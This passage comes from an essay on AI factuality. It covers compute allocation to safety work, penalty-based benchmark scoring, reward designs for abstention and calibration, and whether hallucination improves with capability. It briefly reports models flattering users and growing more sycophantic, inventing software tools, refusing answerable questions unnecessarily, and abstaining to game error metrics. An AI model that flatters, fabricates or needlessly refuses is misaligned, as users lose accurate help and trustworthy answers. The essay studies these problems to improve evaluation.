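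The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The phrase "secured to date" also tied the amount to OpenAI's 2023 capacity. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity then and doubled it every year, reaching 800 after three years. Under the most generous reading, the team would then have had 20 units, or 2.5% of the total. At 5% a year, it would have had five units, or about 0.6%.

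The pledge concerned controlling future systems, not reducing ordinary factual errors. It is relevant here mainly as a test of whether outsiders can rely on such announcements, and anyone who counted the 20% as research spending in 2023 would have been badly wrong.

Anthropic has since reported its actual rather than planned use of computing power. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

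Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a share of all the computing it had secured, while Anthropic reported a share of the computing it used for research. If research took half of Anthropic's computing, safety research would have taken 3% of the total. Anthropic's figure also covers a single week, which may be unusual, because one large training run can use enough chips to shrink every other project's share. Anthropic made the estimate itself, although it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

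Regular disclosure would need common rules about what counts as each kind of work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips run, with its purpose, model and hours, and publish totals for capability research and other work. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to distinguish a company that uses 66% of its computing for capability research from one that uses 20%, the two cases in their example. If they mean six percentage points, however, the totals would be too imprecise to confirm a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

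Their scheme would also mostly hide factuality work unless companies reported it separately. A training run that makes a model both more knowledgeable and more willing to abstain would have to count entirely as safety work or not at all. Companies would have an incentive to call such runs safety work if a high safety share brought them praise or satisfied a regulator.

### Why data centres are not a research budget

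Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than 1,100 times what the NSF planned to spend on AI in fiscal year 2024. The ratio gives a sense of scale, but it is not a comparison of capability research with reliability research.

Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and electrical equipment, while most researchers' salaries come from other budgets. The equipment lasts several years, and most of it has uses besides research. The same data centres run search engines and chatbots, store customers' files, and provide computing that other companies rent. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses a simple model in which an AI company divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. A new data centre could be used for any of the three.

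An infrastructure total can be far larger than a research budget. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that lasts five years, or $2 billion a year. If 40% of the computing goes to research, that is $800 million a year. If safety research gets 6% of that, as at Anthropic, it gets $48 million a year, less than half a percent of the purchase price. The 40% is only an assumption, and the calculation leaves out electricity and staff.

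By the same calculation, a company could double the $48 million for safety research without adding computing capacity. It could move 6% of its research computing from capability work, or take 4% of the computing that serves customers and other uses. In Gan's model, taking computing from customers does not delay new capabilities, but it worsens service in the meantime. A company that competes for customers may find that hard to accept, especially if they cannot see the resulting improvement in reliability.

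## Whether new scoring changes the models that are built

A company that moves computing power to reliability research has less of it for customers, whereas the people who run a benchmark can change its scoring with almost no resources. Kalai and colleagues expect such a change to redirect work that companies already pay for. For that to happen, a penalty for wrong answers has to change which models rank highest, training with a penalty has to change how a model behaves, and developers have to care enough about the new ranking to do that training.

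### Whether a penalty changes the ranking

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). The researchers scored the models in the usual way and under six schemes borrowed from educational testing. They also reworded the ordinary instructions to see how much phrasing alone changed the ranking. The table gives the results for ARC, where n is the number of options and an agreement of 1 means an identical ranking.

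| Scheme | How a model earns points | Agreement with the accuracy ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring, reworded | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | 1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1/(n − 1) if wrong | 0.94 |
| Confidence marking | Low confidence: 1 or 0; medium: 2 or −2; high: 3 or −6 | 0.95 |
| A probability for each option | Brier score | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | Fewer points for each extra attempt | 0.86 |
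| Elimination | Points for ruling out wrong options, 0 if the correct one goes too | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | As above, but −1 for ruling out the correct option | 0.80 |

Negative marking moved the ranking no more than a change of wording did, but the penalty was very mild. With four options, a model loses a third of a point for a wrong answer. The confidence threshold is therefore 25%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly, so a model should still answer whenever it can do better than chance. The best models also got about 98% of the ARC questions right, so they had few doubtful answers to withhold. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the 50% to 90% thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose.

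Some of the changes in rank came from the instructions rather than the scoring. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.863 under ordinary scoring and 0.940 under negative marking. Negative marking can only lower the score for a given set of answers, so the model must have answered differently under the new prompt. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 88.5% of the questions but scored zero when asked for probabilities, probably because it did not give them in the required form. The larger changes in rank under the more complicated schemes may therefore partly reflect difficulty following the answer format.

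*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used a much larger penalty. It tested three commercial products that search a customer's documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A wrong answer lost 4 points, so answering improved the expected score only above 80% confidence. The researchers did not give the products the scoring rule, because they wanted to measure how often each one abstained as sold.

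Each product answered the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified three times, using a library with one web document per question. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues kept these as "canaries" and counted any answer to them as an error, even a true one, since the product must have taken it from the model's memory instead of the library. This rule is sensible for testing whether a product relies only on its documents, but it marks some true statements as false. In the table, the first score in each pair is the published one. The second is recalculated from the paper's counts, with true answers to canaries treated as correct.

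| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 0.968 | 0.2% | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.588 / 0.698 |
| OpenAI RAG | 0.948 | 3.3% | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.757 / 0.777 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 0.866 | 11.1% | 0.840 / 0.844 | 0.767 / 0.777 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

Google's product has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's has the best published score at every penalty. In the recalculated scores, Google's product still leads OpenAI's at a penalty of 1, and the two are almost level at 2. At a penalty of 9, Google's product falls behind CustomGPT.ai's in the published scores but stays ahead in the recalculated ones. A penalty changes the ranking, but less than the paper suggests, and the canary rule accounts for part of the change. OpenAI's published lead over Google at a penalty of 4 narrowly missed the paper's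 standard for statistical significance, and the recalculated lead is only about a third as large.

The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Their product came last of the three at the penalty they chose, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. They also report that the other two products, but not theirs, received an explicit instruction to decline when the documents held no answer.

Penalties for wrong answers change rankings most when models have similar knowledge but guess at very different rates, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on SimpleQA in 2024. When every model answers nearly every question, as on the ARC science questions, a penalty mostly lowers all their scores without changing their order.

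### Whether training on a penalty changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, a program gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. For questions with a known answer, the usual reward is 1 if the reply is correct and 0 otherwise, which encourages guessing just as an accuracy benchmark does.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier term. The model works through the question, then gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

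y − (q − y)².

A correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

An honest attempt with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², while an absurd answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model never gains by giving the absurd answer.

This depends on the Brier penalty having an upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that log-loss, another common rule, has no such limit and could reward deliberate errors. If a model states confidence q, the log-loss penalty is −ln q when it is right and −ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so it would do better to give an absurd answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. Under the Brier rule, the expected reward for the honest attempt is 0.36.

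A model trained this way still answers every question, so the method need not lower its accuracy, but it also does not by itself reduce the number of false statements. Reducing them requires someone to withhold low-confidence answers, for example by hiding every answer with a confidence below 75%.

TruthRL, also from 2025, takes a more direct approach by giving correct answers, abstentions and errors different rewards. GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose eight replies to a hard question include seven wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the usual reward, all eight earn 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. If errors earn −1 and abstentions still earn 0, the average falls to −0.875 and the abstention is the only reply above it, so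 training makes abstaining more likely.

If one of the eight replies is correct, the usual reward puts the abstention below average along with the wrong answers, so training discourages them equally. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the correct answer and the abstention both score above average, with the correct answer highest, and the wrong answers score below. However, a model that learns to abstain will also withhold some answers that would have been right, so its accuracy will usually fall.

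Models that nobody trained to abstain also provide evidence that rewards shape this behaviour. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reviews work by Yin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning made models more likely to invent or misuse software tools when no suitable tool was available, even when the training consisted only of school mathematics problems. The review also covers a study by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, though that figure compares only two pairs of models. Both results fit the idea that a model rewarded only for correct answers learns to answer every question. They also suggest that this habit spreads to subjects outside the training. It would be useful if caution spread in the same way.

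Researchers have since looked for better signals than a single right-or-wrong mark. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. Its stated aim is to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based on entropy, which measures how widely a model's probabilities are spread. It compared this reward with one based on the Brier score alone.

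With methods like these, a developer who wants a better-calibrated model can probably get one. But a commercial model learns from many rewards at once. A reward for admitting ignorance competes with rewards for finishing tasks, solving problems and pleasing users, and a result from a small model trained for one purpose does not show which will affect the commercial model's behavior most.

### Whether developers have responded

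Penalties have reached at least one prominent ranking. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The launch article (Artificial Analysis, 2025) argued that scoring without a penalty encourages models, "and the labs training them", to attempt every question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the main score as

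100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a),

where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. The penalty is therefore 1 and the threshold 50%. The instructions tell models to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't state the threshold. Only three of the 36 models first tested scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth.

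In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one figure, and dropped MMLU-Pro, which gives no credit for abstaining. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5.0.1 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy on the test counts for 10%, and the other 5% is 1 minus the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all replies that are not fully correct. The test also makes up 25% of a separate index for finance and accounting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

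The main index can discourage guessing even when a guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly and a quarter wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and the test contributes 7.5 points out of the index's 100, with 5 for accuracy and 2.5 for the hallucination rate. If the model guesses on another tenth of the questions with a 60% chance of being right, its accuracy rises to 56% but its hallucination rate rises to 66%, and the contribution falls to 7.3. With an 80% chance of being right, the contribution would rise to 7.6.

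In general, for a model with accuracy c and hallucination rate h that gives no partial answers, one more answer raises the index only if its probability of being right exceeds

1/(3 − 2c − h).

At a hallucination rate of 50%, the threshold is 53% for a model with 30% accuracy and 77% for one with 60% accuracy. The index therefore requires more caution from more accurate models, which its designers may not have intended.

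Other parts of the index still favour guessing. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10%. Models are instructed to state their confidence, but the index counts only whether the answer is right. The original exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but the ranking leaves calibration out.

Suppose a model that always answers gets 50% of AA-Omniscience questions right, but only 20% of the tenth it finds hardest. Declining to answer that tenth would raise its index score by about 0.8 points. Doing the same on HLE-Diamond would lower the score by 0.2, still leaving a net gain. The remaining 75% of the index consists mainly of coding, scientific and office tasks. If the model also gave up on a tenth of those at similar odds, it would lose roughly another 1.5 points and score lower than if it had always answered. A developer who wants a high score on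 this index therefore has a reason to train a model to be cautious about facts, provided that the caution doesn't spread to other tasks.

Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, outside the index, that gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination. This extends the idea of a penalty from short answers to long ones. But an unfinished task also gets no credit, so submitting a document that might contain an invented case can't lower a model's score.

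Developers have begun to report similar figures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score with a penalty of 1, and OpenAI's on GPT-6 Luna compares factual error rates between versions. The best score on AA-Omniscience has also risen, from 4.8 at launch to 54 in the copy of the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* a year later, even though the revised questions lower most models' scores.

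None of this evidence shows that a developer changed a model because of a penalty-based benchmark. A company could have raised its score by training a larger model that knows more, or by teaching a model to abstain because customers complained. The timing also counts against the simplest version of the claim, that the new scoring made models more cautious. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which abstained on more than half of the SimpleQA questions, dates from August 2025, a month before Kalai and colleagues published their proposal and three months before AA-Omniscience. OpenAI was evidently able to train a more cautious model while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

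Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A developer could publish the scores of two candidate versions and say whether the penalty changed which one it chose. Outsiders could look for a weaker sign, such as models becoming more cautious on the type of question where an index penalises errors but not on similar questions the index leaves out.

### How a developer could game the score

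The easiest way for a model to avoid errors is to answer fewer questions, and the hallucination rate alone rewards this. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that never answered would have a rate of zero. It would get the full 5 points for avoiding hallucination and none for accuracy, the same total as a model that answers every question and gets half of them right.

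More abstention does not always mean fewer errors. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, CustomGPT.ai's product abstained more than three times as often as OpenAI's but was wrong slightly more often. It declined 289 times on questions that its documents could answer, about a tenth of the total. In nearly nine in ten of these refusals, its search had returned no sources, so a better search engine would probably have helped more than changing how readily it abstained. The penalty score did reflect the problem, because the product forfeited a point with each unnecessary refusal.

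Developers can also tune a model to a known penalty. A model trained for a penalty of 1 will answer even when it is only 51% sure, a threshold far too low for a hospital. Confidence marking, one of the schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*, partly avoids this by testing more than one threshold. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score is p at low confidence, 4p − 2 at medium and 9p − 6 at high. It should therefore choose low confidence when p is below 67%, medium between 67% and 80%, and high above that. A model tuned to only one threshold would sometimes pick the wrong level. However, the low level carries no penalty, so abstaining never improves a model's expected score.

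A developer could also raise a model's score by training it to be less precise when unsure. If the correct figure is 24.8 and the model answers 25, AA-Omniscience counts the answer as partly correct. This neither raises nor lowers the score, and it reduces the hallucination rate just as an abstention does. The rule is still reasonable, since a rounded figure may be useful to the person who asked.

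Errors by automated graders matter more when wrong answers are penalised. If a grader wrongly accepts a false answer, an ordinary test gives the model one undeserved point. With a penalty of four points, the same mistake raises the score by five, because the model also avoids the penalty. Do Rosario and colleagues used three graders from different companies, which agreed unanimously on 98.9% of the answers. In one of the three runs, some graders' votes were missing and a backup rule settled the ties. When the researchers later filled in the missing votes, 12 grades changed, ten of them in CustomGPT.ai's favour. That would have moved its score for the run by about 0.05, more than the recalculated gap between Google and OpenAI. In early trials, a fault in the software that recognised abstentions would also have marked every abstention as an error.

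AA-Omniscience uses a single grader. It was originally a Google model, chosen because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives. Since August 2026 it has been OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A panel of graders would be safer, because the benchmark also ranks OpenAI's models. But short factual answers leave little room for favouritism, and the disagreements in the RAG study were rare.

A penalty for wrong answers does not protect against leaked questions, because a model that has memorised the answers can be confident and right. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues (2025) cite audits that found more than 45% overlap between training data and some question-answering benchmarks. They propose supervised tests with secret questions, a fixed share of which would be replaced each round and published for inspection. They also warn that private tests make everyone depend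 on whoever controls the questions.

Artificial Analysis follows part of this plan. It keeps most AA-Omniscience questions private, and when it revised the test in October 2026, it removed the 600 questions it had published. Across 86 models, scores on the new public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The comparison was made when the revised set launched, before models had much chance to learn the new public questions, so it mainly shows that the two groups are equally hard. If scores on the public questions later rise above those on the private ones, that will be a sign of leakage. According to Artificial Analysis, tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the weight in the September version of the index, up from 40%.

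### Tests of epistemic virtue

Penalties for wrong answers measure one good habit, holding back when unsure. A test of "epistemic virtue" would also measure others, such as stating confidence accurately, staying consistent when a question changes form, and giving up a mistaken answer when there is good reason to. These habits should help on questions that no benchmark contains, and they are harder to fake by memorising facts.

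*Check The Scoreboard* includes simple versions of such tests. One checks whether a model asked to eliminate wrong options rules out the answer it chose when asked for the right one. Larger models and those that reason before answering were generally more consistent than others in the same family. In another scheme, a model is told when its answer is wrong and can try again. The stronger GPT models readily changed their answers, while GPT-5 Nano was among the least likely to do so. But a model that changes its answer whenever it is challenged may simply be compliant, and the scheme cannot detect this because it challenges only wrong answers. A fairer test would sometimes challenge correct answers too.

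Scores from the try-again scheme also predicted users' preferences on LLM Arena, a site where people vote between models' replies, better than ordinary accuracy did. Developers care about that ranking, so this may be the easiest such test to get them to adopt. But matching users' preferences is a poor reason to trust a test of truthfulness, since users' ratings helped push GPT-4o into flattery. The scheme also required a typical model to read about 28 times as much text on SuperGPQA as ordinary scoring did.

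Ravikumar objects that the field already has separate tests. He argues that researchers have built benchmarks for abstention and rewards for training models to abstain, but the leaderboards that decide which releases look best still give no credit for declining to answer. He wants every major benchmark to score errors and abstentions separately, report how often models abstain, publish calibration next to accuracy, and break results down by capability. Kalai and colleagues make the same complaint about separate hallucination tests.

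The objection is now partly out of date. Ravikumar's examples of dominant benchmarks are MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. The current Intelligence Index includes none of these, but it does include AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis added a penalty to its headline figure by including a new test, without rescoring the old ones. A test of consistency or self-correction could be added the same way, and a funder paying for one could ask a leaderboard to agree to include it before any work begins. But if the test counted for 5% of an index, a developer could ignore it completely and make up the loss with a modest improvement in coding.

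## Whether factuality improves along with capability

A developer that cares mainly about coding may still build a more truthful model if factuality improves with general progress. Suppose a foundation pays $1 million for a method that cuts a model's wrong answers from 20% of questions to 15%. If next year's models would have reached 15% anyway, the grant brings the improvement forward by a year at most. If they would have stayed at 20%, the whole improvement is due to the grant.

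### How *Safetywashing* tested the link

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They point out that researchers may do this to win grants, and companies may do it to look responsible.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the results that varied most across the models, and took each model's value on that sum as its capability score. The sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well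 on the others. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. This measure, the Spearman correlation, is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability adds little to them. They treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

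| Measure | What a good result means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | The model picks the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 |
| Brier score | The model is accurate and well calibrated | 0.96 |
| RMS calibration error | Stated confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

A positive number means that more capable models did better. The two calibration measures are compared with accuracy on MMLU, a test of college subjects, instead of with the capability score.

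In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, but within three years more capable models were doing much better on it than less capable ones. Training after pretraining probably explains some of this change, but capability and TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.70 even among models without that training. Leaked questions may also have contributed, since larger models can memorise more of them.

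In this version of the test, a model must choose one statement from a list, so it cannot abstain, and its error rate is 100% minus its accuracy. The correlation is therefore good evidence that more capable models recognise more truths, but not that they abstain when unsure.

The two calibration measures disagree because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. In its usual form, where lower is better, it adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time but always states 85% confidence. Its score is 0.10² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.06. Another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, so its score is 0 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The second model is perfectly calibrated, yet its score is about four times as high. RMS (root mean square) calibration error uses only the squared gap, and it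 had little relation to accuracy. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing two training methods on the same model.

Ren and colleagues use these results to propose a rule for allocating research effort. If scores on a good benchmark of a safety property rise with capability, that property will probably improve anyway as models get better, and researchers may do more good by working on problems that will persist. Applied to factuality, the rule would shift money from helping models know more facts to improving calibration and reducing flattery.

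The rule assumes the improvement would continue without dedicated funding. A correlation across models can't establish that, because a company that can afford a very capable model may also spend more on making it truthful. If it stopped spending, the correlation might weaken. A low correlation doesn't show that a grant would succeed either, since the problem may be too hard. The rule is a sensible guide to where to look first, but a funder also needs evidence that a workable approach exists.

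### Equal accuracy, different error rates

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark offers newer evidence, though it does not repeat the same test. Repeating it properly would require a capability score that excludes factuality, but the company's Intelligence Index has included AA-Omniscience since January 2026.

Results from the benchmark's launch in November 2025 avoid that overlap. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, general intelligence scores did not predict reliability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored poorly on reliability given their general ability, while the older Llama 3.1 405B scored well.

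The table uses leaderboard figures Artificial Analysis published during 2026. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the net score, which deducts a point for each error. For Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy is calculated from the net score and the hallucination rate. The other hallucination rates come from rounded figures, so they may be a few points off.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
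|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The two Gemini 3 models have almost the same accuracy, but the later one makes just over half as many errors. On the 6,000 questions of the first version, the later model gave about 60 fewer correct answers and about 1,100 fewer wrong ones. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model slightly ahead.

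The hallucination rate can mislead in a different way, because Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each wrong on 22% of the questions, but Claude has the higher hallucination rate because it answered more questions correctly, which makes its denominator smaller. Someone comparing only the hallucination rates would think Claude made more false statements.

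Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the November 2026 leaderboard, 4%. Its net score was below the third-highest, which was 46. Since it also made so few errors, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it made version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. On the first version, the best accuracy rose from 56% early in 2026 to 67% in September. This fits the idea that knowledge grows with capability, and model size may be one cause. Artificial Analysis suggested that xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy at the launch because it has three trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

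Error rates changed less steadily. The successive accuracy leaders in the table were wrong on 40%, 37% and 22% of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1, which took the lead in September with 67% accuracy on the first version, was wrong on about 24%. It answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 but probably made no fewer errors, and perhaps slightly more.

The companies' rankings have also changed. At the launch, Anthropic's models did well because they seldom hallucinated, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because of their accuracy. A year later, Anthropic had the most accurate model and Google had the two with the lowest hallucination rates. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Within a year, a company can evidently change how readily its models abstain, even without a large gain in their knowledge.

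### What developers' own figures show

In 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 made more false claims than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, the company's test of questions about people. Since o3 was the more capable model, the result suggests that better reasoning can come with worse factuality.

A model can also make more false claims just by answering more often. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions, getting 40 right and 20 wrong, and a second answers 95, getting 60 right and 35 wrong. The second gives more correct answers but also makes more false claims. Whether it is an improvement depends on the penalty for errors.

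The comparison between o1 and o3 can't show that reasoning caused the extra errors, because companies usually change data, rewards and other training choices between models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) set out a stricter test in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. One specified change must improve reasoning and reduce factual reliability, each by more than a margin fixed in advance. If the change is to training, both versions must start from the same model, differ in no other relevant way, and be tested on the same questions with the same graders. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard.

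Yu and colleagues warn that this leaves the question open and does not show that training for reasoning is harmless. In the studies they cite, some kinds of further training improved factual question answering and others worsened it, while extra thinking time helped one model recall more facts without further training.

OpenAI's later figures mostly show fewer errors, though errors rose with the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna. The figures come from different tests, so they cannot form a single trend.

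AA-Omniscience allows a better comparison of OpenAI's larger models. The hallucination rate was about 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that Astra's accuracy also rose by four points, whereas some other models had become less accurate as they hallucinated less. If Sol answered 55% of the questions correctly and Astra 59%, Sol was wrong on about 41% and Astra on about 21%. Errors would have fallen by about half at any plausible accuracy. A sudden drop after no improvement looks more like a deliberate change in training than a by-product of steady progress, though the scores alone cannot show which it was.

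### What changes when a model can search

Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience without tools, so the benchmark measures what models remember. Web search removes much of the knowledge gap between small and large models, at least for short questions whose answers are easy to find. Some models' near-perfect scores on SimpleQA probably depended on search.

Access to documents does not by itself make a model abstain when they lack the answer. In the test by do Rosario and colleagues, Google's product abstained on only about two questions, so it must have answered most of the 18 whose answers were missing from the library. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add that with retrieval, a search may rank irrelevant passages too high, and that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and may make poor use of what it reads.

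When a model searches, its answer must also be supported by the document it finds, and an answer can be true without that support. A lawyer who asks what a contract requires needs an answer based on that contract, even if a different answer would be right for most contracts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers factuality with two benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and the HHEM leaderboard, which checks whether models' summaries stick to the source text. A model could improve on AA-Omniscience by learning more facts and still do poorly on the HHEM leaderboard.

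More capable models also take on longer tasks, which creates more opportunities for error. If a model writes a report with ten claims, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the report has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false claim. If a better model halves the error rate but writes a report with 100 claims, that chance rises to about 39%. A user of the better model could therefore see more faulty reports even though each claim is more likely to be true. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent may also store a false claim in its memory and rely on it later.

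### Whether some errors can never be removed

Mohsin and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable no matter how large models become. If they are right, neither general progress nor dedicated funding could eliminate it.

The first is a diagonal argument, a kind of proof that goes back to Georg Cantor. Take any list of models that a computer could generate, and number the models and all possible questions. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once.

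But the proof uses invented correct answers, chosen so that the models on its list miss them. It does not show that any model must be wrong about real birthdays or doses of medicine. The invented answers are also computable, so a program outside the list could get them all right. The proof's definition of hallucination covers every reply that differs from the invented answer, which would include "I don't know".

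(Mohsin and colleagues extend the result to infinitely many errors for each model. Their printed proof has a slip, because its rule, k mod (k + 1), always gives k and so selects each model only once. A rule that keeps returning to every model would repair it.)

The second argument uses the halting problem, the task of telling whether a computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a model made only a finite number of mistakes on the problem, a programmer could add a list of corrections and so build the program that Turing ruled out. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes.

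This proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A model allowed to abstain could run the program for a million steps, reply "it stops" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would often be unhelpful. Mohsin and colleagues mention refusal as the alternative to hallucination, but they treat it as a different kind of failure.

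Their third argument, which has more practical force, is that a model of fixed size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, such as birthdays. They calculate that the number of training examples needed grows slightly faster than the number of such facts. This limits what a model can answer from memory, but it does not set a minimum error rate, because a model can abstain or look up what it has not stored. Kalai and colleagues' simple program, which abstains whenever it has no stored or calculated answer, shows that zero errors is possible.

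That program would also be nearly useless. A more useful model has to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and the four models in the *Nature* experiment often failed to do this. Even Gemini 4 Argon, which often abstains, makes some errors. Avoiding all errors is therefore mathematically possible, but a model that answers a wide range of questions will almost certainly make some. A realistic target sets both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered.

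### Which parts need their own effort

General progress seems likely to keep improving recall of facts and resistance to common misconceptions. *Safetywashing* found that both rose with capability, and the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by 11 points within months. Companies also have commercial reasons to build larger models and add search, so a grant whose only aim is to make a model know more would probably add little.

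Abstention and calibration depend more on how developers train a model and choose between versions than on how capable it is. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had almost equal accuracy but very different error rates, and calibration was only weakly related to accuracy in 2024. The case for separate work on flattery is stronger because flattery got worse as models became more capable, although that result also needs repeating on current models. There is less evidence on faithfulness to documents and accuracy in long reports, but knowing more facts is unlikely to solve either problem by itself.

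Dedicated work on factuality does not always require outside funding. Google and OpenAI each cut their models' errors by nearly half between releases, and customers who notice false answers give them some reason to continue. A funder could ask applicants to test their method on an older and a newer model from the same developer, counting errors and abstentions separately. If most of the method's benefit disappears on the newer model, other progress is probably already solving the problem.

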